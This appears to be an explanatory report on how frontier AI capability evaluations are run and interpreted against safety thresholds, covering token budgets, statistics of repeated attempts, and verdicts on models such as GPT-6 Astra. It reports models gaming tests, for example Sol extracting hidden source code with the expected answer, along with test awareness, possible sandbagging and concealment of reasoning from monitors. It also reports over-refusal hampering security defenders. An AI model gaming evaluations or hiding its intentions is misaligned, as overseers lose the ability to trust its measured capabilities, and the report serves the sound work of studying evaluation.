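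METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion mainly because of evidence from outside Anthropic. METR had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR is a useful check on Anthropic, although Anthropic could have vetoed the review during this pilot.

### What changed by August

The tests were even less informative for Mythos Preview in April. The model beat the best human results on every one of Anthropic's automated research tasks, according to hugobowne. In one task, which is to make a small program run faster, its best version was 399 times as fast as the original, compared with 190 times for Opus 4.6 and 252 times for the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic surveyed 18 staff and again concluded that the model could not replace its researchers, especially senior ones, but with less confidence than for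 any earlier model.

Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August 2026. In a Benzinga story carried by Webull, the company said that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace. It was less sure of this than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models. It still judged that no model had crossed the threshold, but it raised its risk rating from "very low" in February to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reported that the company saw signs of acceleration in its models' ability to do research.

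The August report covered an unreleased system, Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described it as more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had released. thezvi notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, or about a month's normal progress. But it scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how well a model can stand in for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. thezvi suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for research and did not bother with many general skills.

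If he is right, Model 2 shows a weakness in any rule based on a general index. A company could build an AI that is much better at AI research but scores barely higher on the index. The acceleration would appear only later, in the models it helped to build. There is also no outside evidence of the kind that reassured METR about Opus 4.6, because the public cannot use Model 2 and report what it can do.

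Anthropic has also reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's software in June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected*. This figure doesn't measure the pace of research. A company could hand most of its programming to AI and still wait just as many months for experiments, as in the 20-day example.

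## Why a test can understate what a model can do

When the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) first ran Mythos Preview on a simulated cyberattack called Cooling Tower, the model failed. AISI reported that the model had got stuck on the IT sections, so the test didn't show how it would have handled the others. A newer version of the same model completed the exercise in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

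A success shows that a model can do a task, provided it neither cheated nor repeated an answer it had seen before, but a failure shows only that the model failed with the tools, wording and computing power used in that attempt. Elicitation is the work of getting a model's best performance in a test, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model gets and the best score anyone could get from it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a capability is really a claim about a test set-up unless it comes with a description of the elicitation.

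Karnofsky's point that failing an easy test is strong evidence of inability holds if the testers gave the model at least as much help as a real attacker would and measured the right kind of performance. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes a model's average performance from its best case, meaning what it can do with enough resources to work around incidental failures such as a broken server. A customer choosing between products cares about the average, but the best case matters for assessing attacks because an attacker may need only one success.

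### Computing budget

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may use on each attempt. AISI measures hacking ability by a time horizon. Here, a model with a two-hour horizon completes tasks that take human experts two hours 80% of the time. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading models' horizon from roughly two hours to 14.

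A token limit affects long tasks most. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task grows roughly in line with the time a person needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a model gets a full attempt at the short tasks but may run out partway through the long ones, which are usually closer to a real attack. The 32-step network attack that Anterola and colleagues used as their main indicator is an AISI exercise called The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

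An ordinary criminal could afford the large token budgets that some tasks require. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, AISI's attempts had a limit of 50 million tokens and cost about $10 on average, and each cost less than $60. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI suggests that a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold.

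Giving a model more tokens does not always improve its score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper by AISI researchers, reports results for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. Ten times the usual token budget added about 12 percentage points on very hard mathematics problems, though the researchers used only twelve problems. Far larger budgets than usual added less than half a percentage point on medical questions. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The other two, the oldest and the newest, had levelled off, probably because the oldest could go no further and the newest was already completing most of the steps.

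AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance in hacking, where it can run code or try out an exploit. A model giving advice on growing a pathogen usually can't check its work this way, so the token budget may matter less in tests of biological knowledge, but none of the seven benchmarks covers weapons.

A small token budget can also distort the inexpensive comparison with an older model that developers often run first. Newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens, so two models may look about equal on a small budget even though the newer one would be far ahead on a large one. A developer relying on the small-budget result might then skip the more demanding tests. The AISI researchers recommend comparing models across the same wide range of budgets.

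### Tools, prompts and repeated attempts

A model can use a large budget only if the surrounding software allows it. For example, AISI's software summarises the earlier parts of a model's work when the full record becomes too long for the model to read at once, so the model can continue the task. The researchers deliberately kept their methods simple, so a determined attacker with software built for one kind of attack might do better.

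Letting models submit more than one answer, and counting a question as solved if any answer was right, also raised scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the gain was about 9 percentage points when the models got no feedback and 25 when they learned whether each answer was correct. Which figure is relevant to a threat depends on how soon the attacker would get feedback. A hacker finds out quickly whether an exploit works, while someone following instructions for making a toxin may not know for weeks whether the instructions were right.

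Dividing a fixed budget among ten attempts raised the share of these questions that models solved at least once from 42% to 61%. On the mathematics problems the gain was only about three points, and some of the newest models did worse, because each attempt had less room for a long solution. Testers therefore can't assume many short attempts will reveal as much as one long one.

The wording of a task also affects the result, and the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to phrase the same request in several ways. Attackers can also switch between models. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) claims in its subtitle that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance, but it pools results from 21 models, so the figure doesn't measure any single model's elicitation gap.

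### Further training and refusals

A thief could fine-tune a stolen model to be better at one dangerous task, and fine-tuning is cheap enough that the thief would not need a frontier developer's budget. A test of the developer's own version would miss that improvement. Of the two versions of Mythos Preview, only the newer one completed Cooling Tower, which gives some idea of how much a model can change without a new release. AISI did not isolate the cause of the newer version's improvement.

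Refusals lower a model's score without showing that it lacks skill. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions about dangerous chemistry and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly. Its score is 45%, but without the refusals it could be anywhere from 45% to 85%. The forum advises developers to distinguish refusals from inability, and the most direct way is to test a version that doesn't refuse. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received both the final model and a "railfree" version from OpenAI. Outside testers who can use only the public product can't make this comparison.

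### Improvements found after release

People can find better ways to use a model after its developer has finished testing it. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published a study of models released in or before November 2025. They found that the newer models could make productive use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allowed. This changed the best available estimate of what those models could do, even though the models themselves were the same. The lower limits had been reasonable, because extra tokens had rarely helped earlier models.

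Falling prices can also make a test result out of date. An attack that takes a billion tokens may be too expensive for most criminals when a model comes out but affordable a year later. A developer that wants its result to remain valid after release therefore needs the model to score below the threshold by some margin.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also score below its ability because it recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. This error is harder to measure than the error from a small budget. Testers can raise a budget and see how the score changes, but they have no equally simple way to find out how much the change in behaviour lowers the score.

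When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used an AI system to review the model's written reasoning for signs of strategic underperformance. METR concluded that such underperformance was unlikely, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), but the review found many cases of cheating. A year later, METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. METR did not report that Sol had scored lower as a result.

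Besides reading the reasoning, METR asks the developer to complete a checklist about anything that might make the results misleading. Both methods depend on the developer's cooperation. Reading the reasoning also works only while the reasoning stays accurate, so METR was reassured that OpenAI does not train its models against their written reasoning, because such training could teach them to conceal their intentions. METR warns that a future model with fewer visible signs of misbehaviour could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. It says testers would need deep access to a company's internal systems to rule that out.

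### Scores that are too high

Other errors make a model look more capable than it is. If a question and its answer appeared in the training data, the model may repeat the answer without being able to work it out, a problem known as contamination. Developers can remove known test questions from the training data, and testers can keep their questions secret. Neither precaution fully solves the problem, because training tasks may closely resemble secret test tasks, as *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* points out. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold when companies rely on their own private tests, according to Anterola and colleagues.

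Models also cheat. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one of METR's tasks, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built a benchmark that measures how often models take such shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that in October 2026 the rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

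### Three readings of one model

METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with its standard software. METR was trying to measure Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a software task would take a human if Sol could complete it in half of its attempts. The estimate depended on how METR treated the attempts in which Sol cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
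|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task, solving it honestly three times, failing twice and cheating five times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the testers discard those attempts and 80% if cheating counts as success. The same ten attempts can therefore put the task beyond the model's 50% horizon or well within it, depending on how the testers score cheating.

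None of these treatments is right for every purpose. Counting cheating as failure can understate the ability of a model that would have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. Discarding the attempts can overstate the ability of a model that cheats mainly when it is stuck, because the remaining attempts will be unusually successful. In Sol's case, discarding them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success is a poor way to measure software engineering, but it makes more sense for a threshold on hacking, because breaking into a test's hidden files takes some of the same skill.

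METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. The conclusion may well be correct, but METR's own measurement did little to support it, and some of the other evidence came from OpenAI, whose model METR was assessing.

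### From the test to real work

A model that passes a test without cheating may still fail at real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam argues that time horizons based on benchmarks greatly overstate what models can do in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* partly supports this view. The company estimated that by October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

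These are OpenAI's own estimates of how agents fared in everyday use, which is closer to average performance than to the best case. They are still a reason not to treat a horizon of 11 hours as the ability to do any 11-hour job. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark, and much research is not like that. In November 2026, METR added tasks requiring more judgement to its tests, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

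AISI's hacking exercises simulate small networks that nobody is defending, and the model starts with access to them. A model that completes one of these exercises, The Last Ones, has shown that it can carry out a long attack under those conditions, but it might still fail against a company whose staff notice the intrusion.

### When every strong model passes

A test is saturated when the strongest models all score at or near the maximum. Passing still shows that a model can do the hardest task in the test, but if the threshold lies beyond that task, the test cannot distinguish a model just below the threshold from one far above it.

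AISI's set of short hacking tasks contains only six that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. It therefore keeps the limit so that it can compare models and follow the trend, even though it knows the limit understates what they can do. This is a reasonable way to track progress, but the resulting horizon is not an upper limit on what an attacker could do.

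Saturation also makes estimates less certain. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To find where a model's ability ends, testers need tasks that it fails, and METR had too few of them. METR's November update added much longer tasks, but the title of the accompanying post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), continues that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks are also harder to calibrate. Someone has to spend a month on a month-long task to time it properly, so testers often rely on an expert's guess.

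### What a test report has to state

If a company reports only that its new model failed The Last Ones, a regulator can conclude very little. The regulator could conclude more if the company reported that the final version of the model, with its refusals removed, made ten attempts with 100 million tokens each. The model had standard hacking tools, and two engineers had spent three weeks improving its prompts and software. It never got past step 20 and had stopped making progress by 40 million tokens.

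The regulator could now reasonably infer that an attacker with similar tools and a similar budget would probably fail too, although with only ten attempts the result could be partly due to chance. It could also see what the company had not tested, such as what a thief might achieve by training the model further. If the model had still been making progress when its tokens ran out, the regulator would know to treat the result as a minimum estimate of the model's ability. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether a larger budget still lets a model complete harder tasks.

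If a model succeeds, the report also has to state how the testers looked for and scored cheating, and whether the model could have seen the tasks in training. When AISI and Irregular published their study, some organisations were reporting the limits they placed on models, but the practice was not yet consistent.

If a threshold specifies a test but not how many tokens the model may use or how much work goes into elicitation, a company could keep its model's score below the threshold by reducing either.

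## How much evidence shows a crossing

A developer might give its model a large budget and good tools, remove its refusals, and find that it completes a dangerous exercise once in ten attempts. Whoever decides whether the model has crossed the threshold can then reach one of three verdicts. "Crossed" means the evidence shows that the model has the capability. "Ruled out" means the evidence shows, with stated confidence, that the model lacks it. "Not ruled out" covers every other case, including a model that nobody has tested properly.

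A false alarm is a verdict of "crossed" on a model that is below the threshold, and a missed crossing is a verdict of "ruled out" on a model that is above it. A verdict of "not ruled out" describes only the evidence, so it can't be either error, but the developer still has to decide whether to treat the model as dangerous. Treating every doubtful model as dangerous leads to more false alarms, while treating doubtful models as safe leads to more missed crossings. Better testing reduces both errors but never removes all doubt, so a rule has to settle who bears the remaining risk of error.

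### Who has to prove it

A false alarm largely harms people with legitimate work to do. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many security professionals were finding that frontier models refused their requests, because companies were trying to keep the same skills from criminals. OpenAI warned that the extra checks on Astra could slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious link to security. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers later used GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for security work, to find 81 unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity. Flaws like these stay open longer when defenders have to wait for the model that can find them. Restrictions hinder defenders equally whether the alarm is true or false,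 but they provide some protection only when it is true.

If a company misses a crossing, attackers get access to the capability without the safeguards meant for it. A company that runs the model on its own computers can withdraw access once it notices the mistake, but it can't do so after publishing the weights.

A small calculation shows how the two costs bear on the burden of proof. Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed crossing. Treating the model as over the threshold has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and treating it as under has an expected cost of p × M. Caution is cheaper when

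p > F ÷ (F + M)

If adding unneeded safeguards is as bad as missing a crossing, the developer should add safeguards once a crossing is more likely than not. If missing a crossing is 19 times as bad, the developer should add them once the probability exceeds 5%. Nobody has a good estimate of how bad either error is, but the threshold depends only on their ratio, and for weapons that could kill thousands of people it is hard to argue that the ratio is close to one.

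Incentives also favour putting the burden of proof on the developer. If outsiders have to prove a crossing, the developer gains by testing as little as possible, since missing evidence counts in its favour. Outsiders also can't test an unreleased model unless the developer lets them. Requiring the developer to rule a crossing out gives it a reason to produce the evidence. It still has a reason to test badly, because failing to elicit a model's capabilities makes a capable model look safe, so the burden of proof has to include showing that the test was good.

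The main objection is that nobody can meet this burden if it is taken literally. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published account of the model's tests and safeguards, describes the results as a lower bound on what Astra can do. Every capability test gives only a lower bound, so a regulator who demanded certainty would leave all capable models at "not ruled out", and the verdict would no longer separate dangerous models from merely unfamiliar ones. The regulator has to ask instead for a stated level of confidence under stated conditions. A developer with a weak model can meet that requirement with little testing, because a model that fails the easy tests doesn't need to be given the hard ones.

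Extending existing safeguards to a new model also takes much less work than building them did, so F falls, and so does the probability at which caution is worthwhile. In December 2025, OpenAI announced that it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach its High level for cyber capability. A new capability level can require more work. The Critical safeguards did not exist when OpenAI first needed them, and it delayed parts of Astra's development to build and test them. It is reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before a long halt than before a routine extension of existing protections, though less so when the halt would hold back a step that nobody can undo, such as publishing weights.

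### Ten attempts at a 32-step attack

AISI's exercise The Last Ones shows how much a few attempts can establish. The model starts with access to a simulated company network and must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. This requires mapping the network, exploiting flaws, stealing login details, moving from machine to machine and working out how unfamiliar software works. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* groups the exercise's 32 steps into nine milestones, so even a failed attempt shows how far the model got.

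AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step of the test. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished six times in ten.

A model's success rate over ten attempts is only an estimate of its true success rate, the share it would achieve over a very large number of attempts under the same conditions. A model with a true rate of 30% will often succeed two or four times in ten instead of three, and it will fail all ten about one time in 35.

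An exact 95% interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, contains the true rates that fit the result reasonably well. It leaves out any rate so low that the model would do this well less than 2.5% of the time, and any rate so high that the model would do this badly less than 2.5% of the time. After ten failures the upper end is the rate p at which ten failures in a row have a 2.5% chance:

(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/10) ≈ 0.31

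| Model | Complete attacks | Exact 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| GPT-5.5, according to Anterola and colleagues | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, according to AISI | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

These intervals are wide, so the rise from three successes to six is not clear evidence of improvement. If both versions had a true success rate of about 45%, ten attempts each would still produce a gap of at least three successes about a quarter of the time. Better evidence of improvement is that the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, the exercise its predecessor had failed.

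Anterola and colleagues list a success rate below 5% for the models that never finished, but ten failures are too few to support that figure. A model with a true success rate of 5% fails ten times in a row about 60% of the time, and even one with a true rate of 20% does so about 11% of the time.

Some of the failures are also less informative than the count suggests. Claude Opus 4.5 appears in their table with no successes in 15 attempts, but AISI ran 15 attempts with up to 10 million tokens and only five with up to 100 million. Because AISI found that models kept making progress as their budgets grew, the shorter attempts are weak evidence about how often the model would succeed with 100 million tokens. Only the five longer attempts count for much, and five failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 52%.

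The burden of proof determines which end of the interval to compare with the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 5% chance of completing the attack. A developer that has to rule out a crossing needs the upper end of the interval to be below 5%, and none of the models in the table comes close. A regulator that has to prove a crossing needs the lower end to be above 5%, and both versions of Mythos Preview meet that standard. Opus 4.6 meets neither standard, so its verdict is "not ruled out".

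### How many failures rule out a success rate

To rule out a 5% success rate with 95% confidence, a tester needs 59 consecutive failures. A model with a 5% success rate has a 0.95ⁿ chance of failing n times in a row, and that chance must be at most 5%. It is 5.1% for 58 failures and 4.8% for 59.

| True success rate to rule out | Failures in a row needed, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
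| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

This calculation is one-sided because the tester only wants to know that the rate is not too high. The intervals in the earlier table are two-sided, with 2.5% at each end, and by that stricter standard it takes 72 failures to rule out a rate above 5%. Ten failures rule out rates above 26% on the one-sided standard and above 31% on the two-sided one. A single success raises the number of attempts needed to rule out a true rate above 5% from 59 to 93, though it does not prove that the rate is that high.

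A success rate as low as 5% matters because attackers can try again. Twenty independent attempts at 5% each have a 64% chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts would not be fully independent, since a company that notices the first intrusion may close the route.

A frontier developer can afford to run an exercise 59 times. If each attempt cost $120, twice the most that AISI paid for any attempt in its study with Irregular, the total would be about $7,000. The harder problem is that all 59 attempts would be on the same simulated network. They would give a precise estimate of the model's success rate there, but the rate might be very different on a network with different software. More attempts also wouldn't make up for the lack of defenders, and AISI notes that the model isn't even penalized for setting off an alert.

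Benchmarks made of many short tasks give more precise scores but test less relevant skills. CyberGym, which Anterola and colleagues consider as a further indicator, has 1,507 tasks based on real software flaws, so a model that solves 20% of them has a confidence interval of only about 18% to 22%. But the tasks test whether a model can trigger a known flaw, which is a small part of an attack.

### When one success is enough

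Anterola and colleagues use these intervals in the minimum threshold they propose for cyberattacks. The tester fixes the number of attempts, the software and a budget of 100 million tokens in advance. The model has crossed the threshold if the lower end of its exact interval is above zero. They state the rule this way so that the verdict does not depend on "a single noisy draw".

It does depend on one, though. With no successes, the lower end of the interval is exactly zero. With one success in n attempts it is

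1 − 0.975^(1/n)

which is always above zero. For one success in ten attempts it is about 0.25%, and for one in a thousand it is about 0.0025%. The interval never changes the verdict, so the rule amounts to "one success".

If one success counts as a crossing, the verdict depends on how many attempts the tester makes. A model with a true success rate of 1% has about a 10% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Fixing the number in advance prevents a developer from stopping early because the model has not yet succeeded. The choice of number still matters, since a ten-attempt test would miss a model with a 5% success rate more often than not.

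One success can still be a sensible standard when a model can't complete the task by guessing. A single correct answer on a four-option multiple-choice test is worthless as evidence, because a model that knows nothing gets a quarter of the questions right, but no model completes a 32-step attack by guessing. If the testers have checked that the model did not cheat or repeat a solution from its training data, one complete run shows that it can do the task under those conditions. The run doesn't show how often the model would succeed, but an attacker may not care much about that. The consequence of crossing the threshold in this proposal is also moderate, since the model needs stronger safeguards but may still be developed and released.

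The rule works poorly when a success can be spurious or the consequence is severe. If a regulator ran 50 different exercises and each had a 1% chance of a false pass, say from a grading error, a harmless model would have about a 40% chance of passing at least one. Before halting a company's work because of one success, the regulator should inspect the record of that run and have the model repeat the exercise.

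A stricter rule would require the lower end of the interval to exceed some positive rate, such as 5%, which takes three successes in ten attempts. GPT-5.5 would then have crossed the threshold on AISI's count of three successes, but not on Anterola and colleagues' count of two, which they attribute to OpenAI's report on the model. Under the one-success rule, it would have crossed on either count. This supports Anterola and colleagues' argument that the line between none and some will be harder to dispute than any particular percentage.

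### Trials with people

Hacking exercises test a model working alone, but thresholds for biological weapons mostly concern what a person can do with a model's help. The most direct evidence for these thresholds therefore comes from trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't. Such trials produce far fewer results than a benchmark, and each result costs much more.

Anthropic has reported uplifts of 1.82 and 1.97 from its trials, against a threshold of 2. An uplift of 2 means that people with the model scored twice as high as people without it. Both figures are below the threshold, but Anthropic gave no uncertainty intervals, and 1.97 is so close to 2 that readers would need one to judge whether the true uplift is below 2.

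Suppose that in a hypothetical trial, ten people without the model score 30 points on average and ten people with it score 59, a ratio of 1.97. Individual scores in each group typically differ from the average by about 15 points. The 95% interval for the ratio then runs from roughly 1.4 to 2.8, so the model could be comfortably below the threshold of 2 or above it. With a hundred people in each group, the interval would narrow to about 1.8 to 2.2, which still includes 2. In either case, a developer that bears the burden of proof could not claim to have ruled out a doubling.

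A randomised trial published in 2026 had 153 novices attempt laboratory work, some with AI models from mid-2025 and some without. Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the whole sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). These completions are too few to show that the models were useless to novices or got in their way.

The trial had so few successes, though, that it could hardly have detected anything but a very large effect. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 2.8. The models could therefore have made novices much less likely to succeed, or more than doubled their chances. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the trial would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as it had. The result is still evidence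 against a very large effect. If the models had raised the success rate to 30%, about 23 people in that group would have finished instead of four.

Anthropic's trials score what people write, so they can cover nearly every stage of an attack and give every participant a graded score. But a good written plan may fail in the lab, and a model may improve the plan more than it improves anyone's chance of carrying it out. The randomised trial measured physical work, which is much closer to what limits an attacker. Because people were assigned to groups at random, a large difference is unlikely to have come from one group being more able. The trial's weakness is that success is rare. Researchers can get more information from the same number of people by also recording how many complete each stage, although progress on one stage may not carry over to the whole.

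Neither trial settles the question for today's models, because a laboratory trial takes months to organise and run, and developers release stronger models before the results appear.

### The verdicts on particular models

Most of the well-known designations began when a developer could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the stricter set of protections that its policy then required for models that could significantly help people make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had crossed this threshold, but it had not determined that it had. Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and rated it High for biological risk, also as a precaution. OpenAI had warned in June that such models were coming, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk,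 company says* (2025).

| Date | Model | Designation | Verdict behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3, for biological and chemical weapons | Not ruled out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biological and chemical | Not ruled out |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cyber | Not ruled out |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High, cyber and biological and chemical | "Treated as" High |
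| 7 August 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Possibly Critical, cyber | Not ruled out |
| 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical, cyber | Crossed |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | High, biological and chemical | Not ruled out |
| 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical, cyber | Crossed |

OpenAI's wording does not always distinguish models found to have reached a threshold from models treated that way as a precaution. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI says it is "treating" all three models as High, including Luna, the cheapest. A month later, it described Sol as a model it had "assessed" at the High threshold for cyber capability, which sounds like a finding. In the summary of results in Astra's system card, OpenAI says the model reaches High in biology, but in the detailed section it explains that it is treating the model as High out of caution.

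#### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Astra's cyber rating is the clearest example of a verdict changing. At the first announcement, on 7 August, OpenAI had a few days of internal test results and expert opinions. On 18 August, it still described the evidence as preliminary and wrote that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. The verdict of 1 September came after further tests.

The case included stronger evidence than the benchmark scores. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected contamination. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

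Tests on real, widely used software were more persuasive. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a browser, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

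Irregular's independent tests of Astra had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Astra did not successfully attack any fully hardened target, and it solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

These failures are limited evidence against the verdict. If the seven challenges are a fair sample of very hard targets, seven failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 41%. Astra's successes in OpenAI's tests show that it can break into at least two hardened systems. The evidence supports "crossed" if a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems, but that is a dispute about wording that more runs would not resolve. OpenAI ran the decisive tests itself and has withheld the details because the flaws may still be unpatched, so outsiders mostly have to take its word for the results.

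Showing that GPT-6 Cyber had crossed the threshold took much less new evidence. OpenAI reported that the model beat Astra on most cybersecurity tasks, including those that Astra had not refused. If Astra has crossed the threshold, a more skilled version of it has too. The company's other results also support this conclusion. CNA's list of them includes working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown.

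#### Why biology stayed at "not ruled out"

To assess Astra's biological and chemical weapons capabilities, OpenAI gave it four tests of laboratory knowledge and compared its scores with cutoffs based on expert performance. Astra refused some of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated an upper bound on its scores by counting each refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Line | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
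|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra was above the line on three of the four tests, but on the test of rarely written knowledge it was above only because of the adjustment. Its adjusted score on that test is 54 out of 60. The exact confidence interval for that score starts just below 80%, so even the most generous reading leaves it slightly uncertain whether Astra is above the line. OpenAI suspects that this test and the one on unpublished procedures no longer distinguish between strong models, and it acknowledges that further laboratory trials could change its conclusion. "Not ruled out" is the right verdict on this evidence. Answering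 questions about laboratory work is necessary for guiding a novice through it, but it may not be sufficient.

The same logic can support ruling a capability out, if the test measures something an attacker cannot do without. OpenAI concluded that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical in biology because it fell short on all four tests of skills related to designing new pathogens. Astra came closest on a test of predicting how well altered virus shells would package their contents, scoring 0.528 against a cutoff of 0.600. OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts when setting the cutoffs for the other three tests, and it calls all the cutoffs preliminary.

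The conclusion depends on the assumption that these skills are bottlenecks. A model might help an expert in other ways, such as with ideas or planning, and OpenAI's tests for this level would not detect that help. OpenAI lists both ideas and planning among the bottlenecks it wants future evaluations to monitor.

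## When to test and how much margin to leave

A verdict of "ruled out" applies only to the version of the model tested, on the day of the test. Afterwards the developer may train the model further, give it better tools or start using it to build its successor, and the next test may be months away. A model that was just below a threshold in March could be well above it by June without anyone knowing. When the developer finds out, it may still lack the safeguards required at that threshold, because some take months to build.

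Developers can allow for both delays by leaving a margin. They act when a model reaches an alert threshold, a lower test result which warns that the model may soon reach the capability threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that companies leave margins and specify their safeguards in advance, because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. It found that companies tend to promise only that they will develop safeguards, without specifying them.

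### Placing an alert threshold

The margin depends on how much the model can improve between tests, how much more capability an attacker could get from it than the test did, and how much it can improve while the developer builds safeguards.

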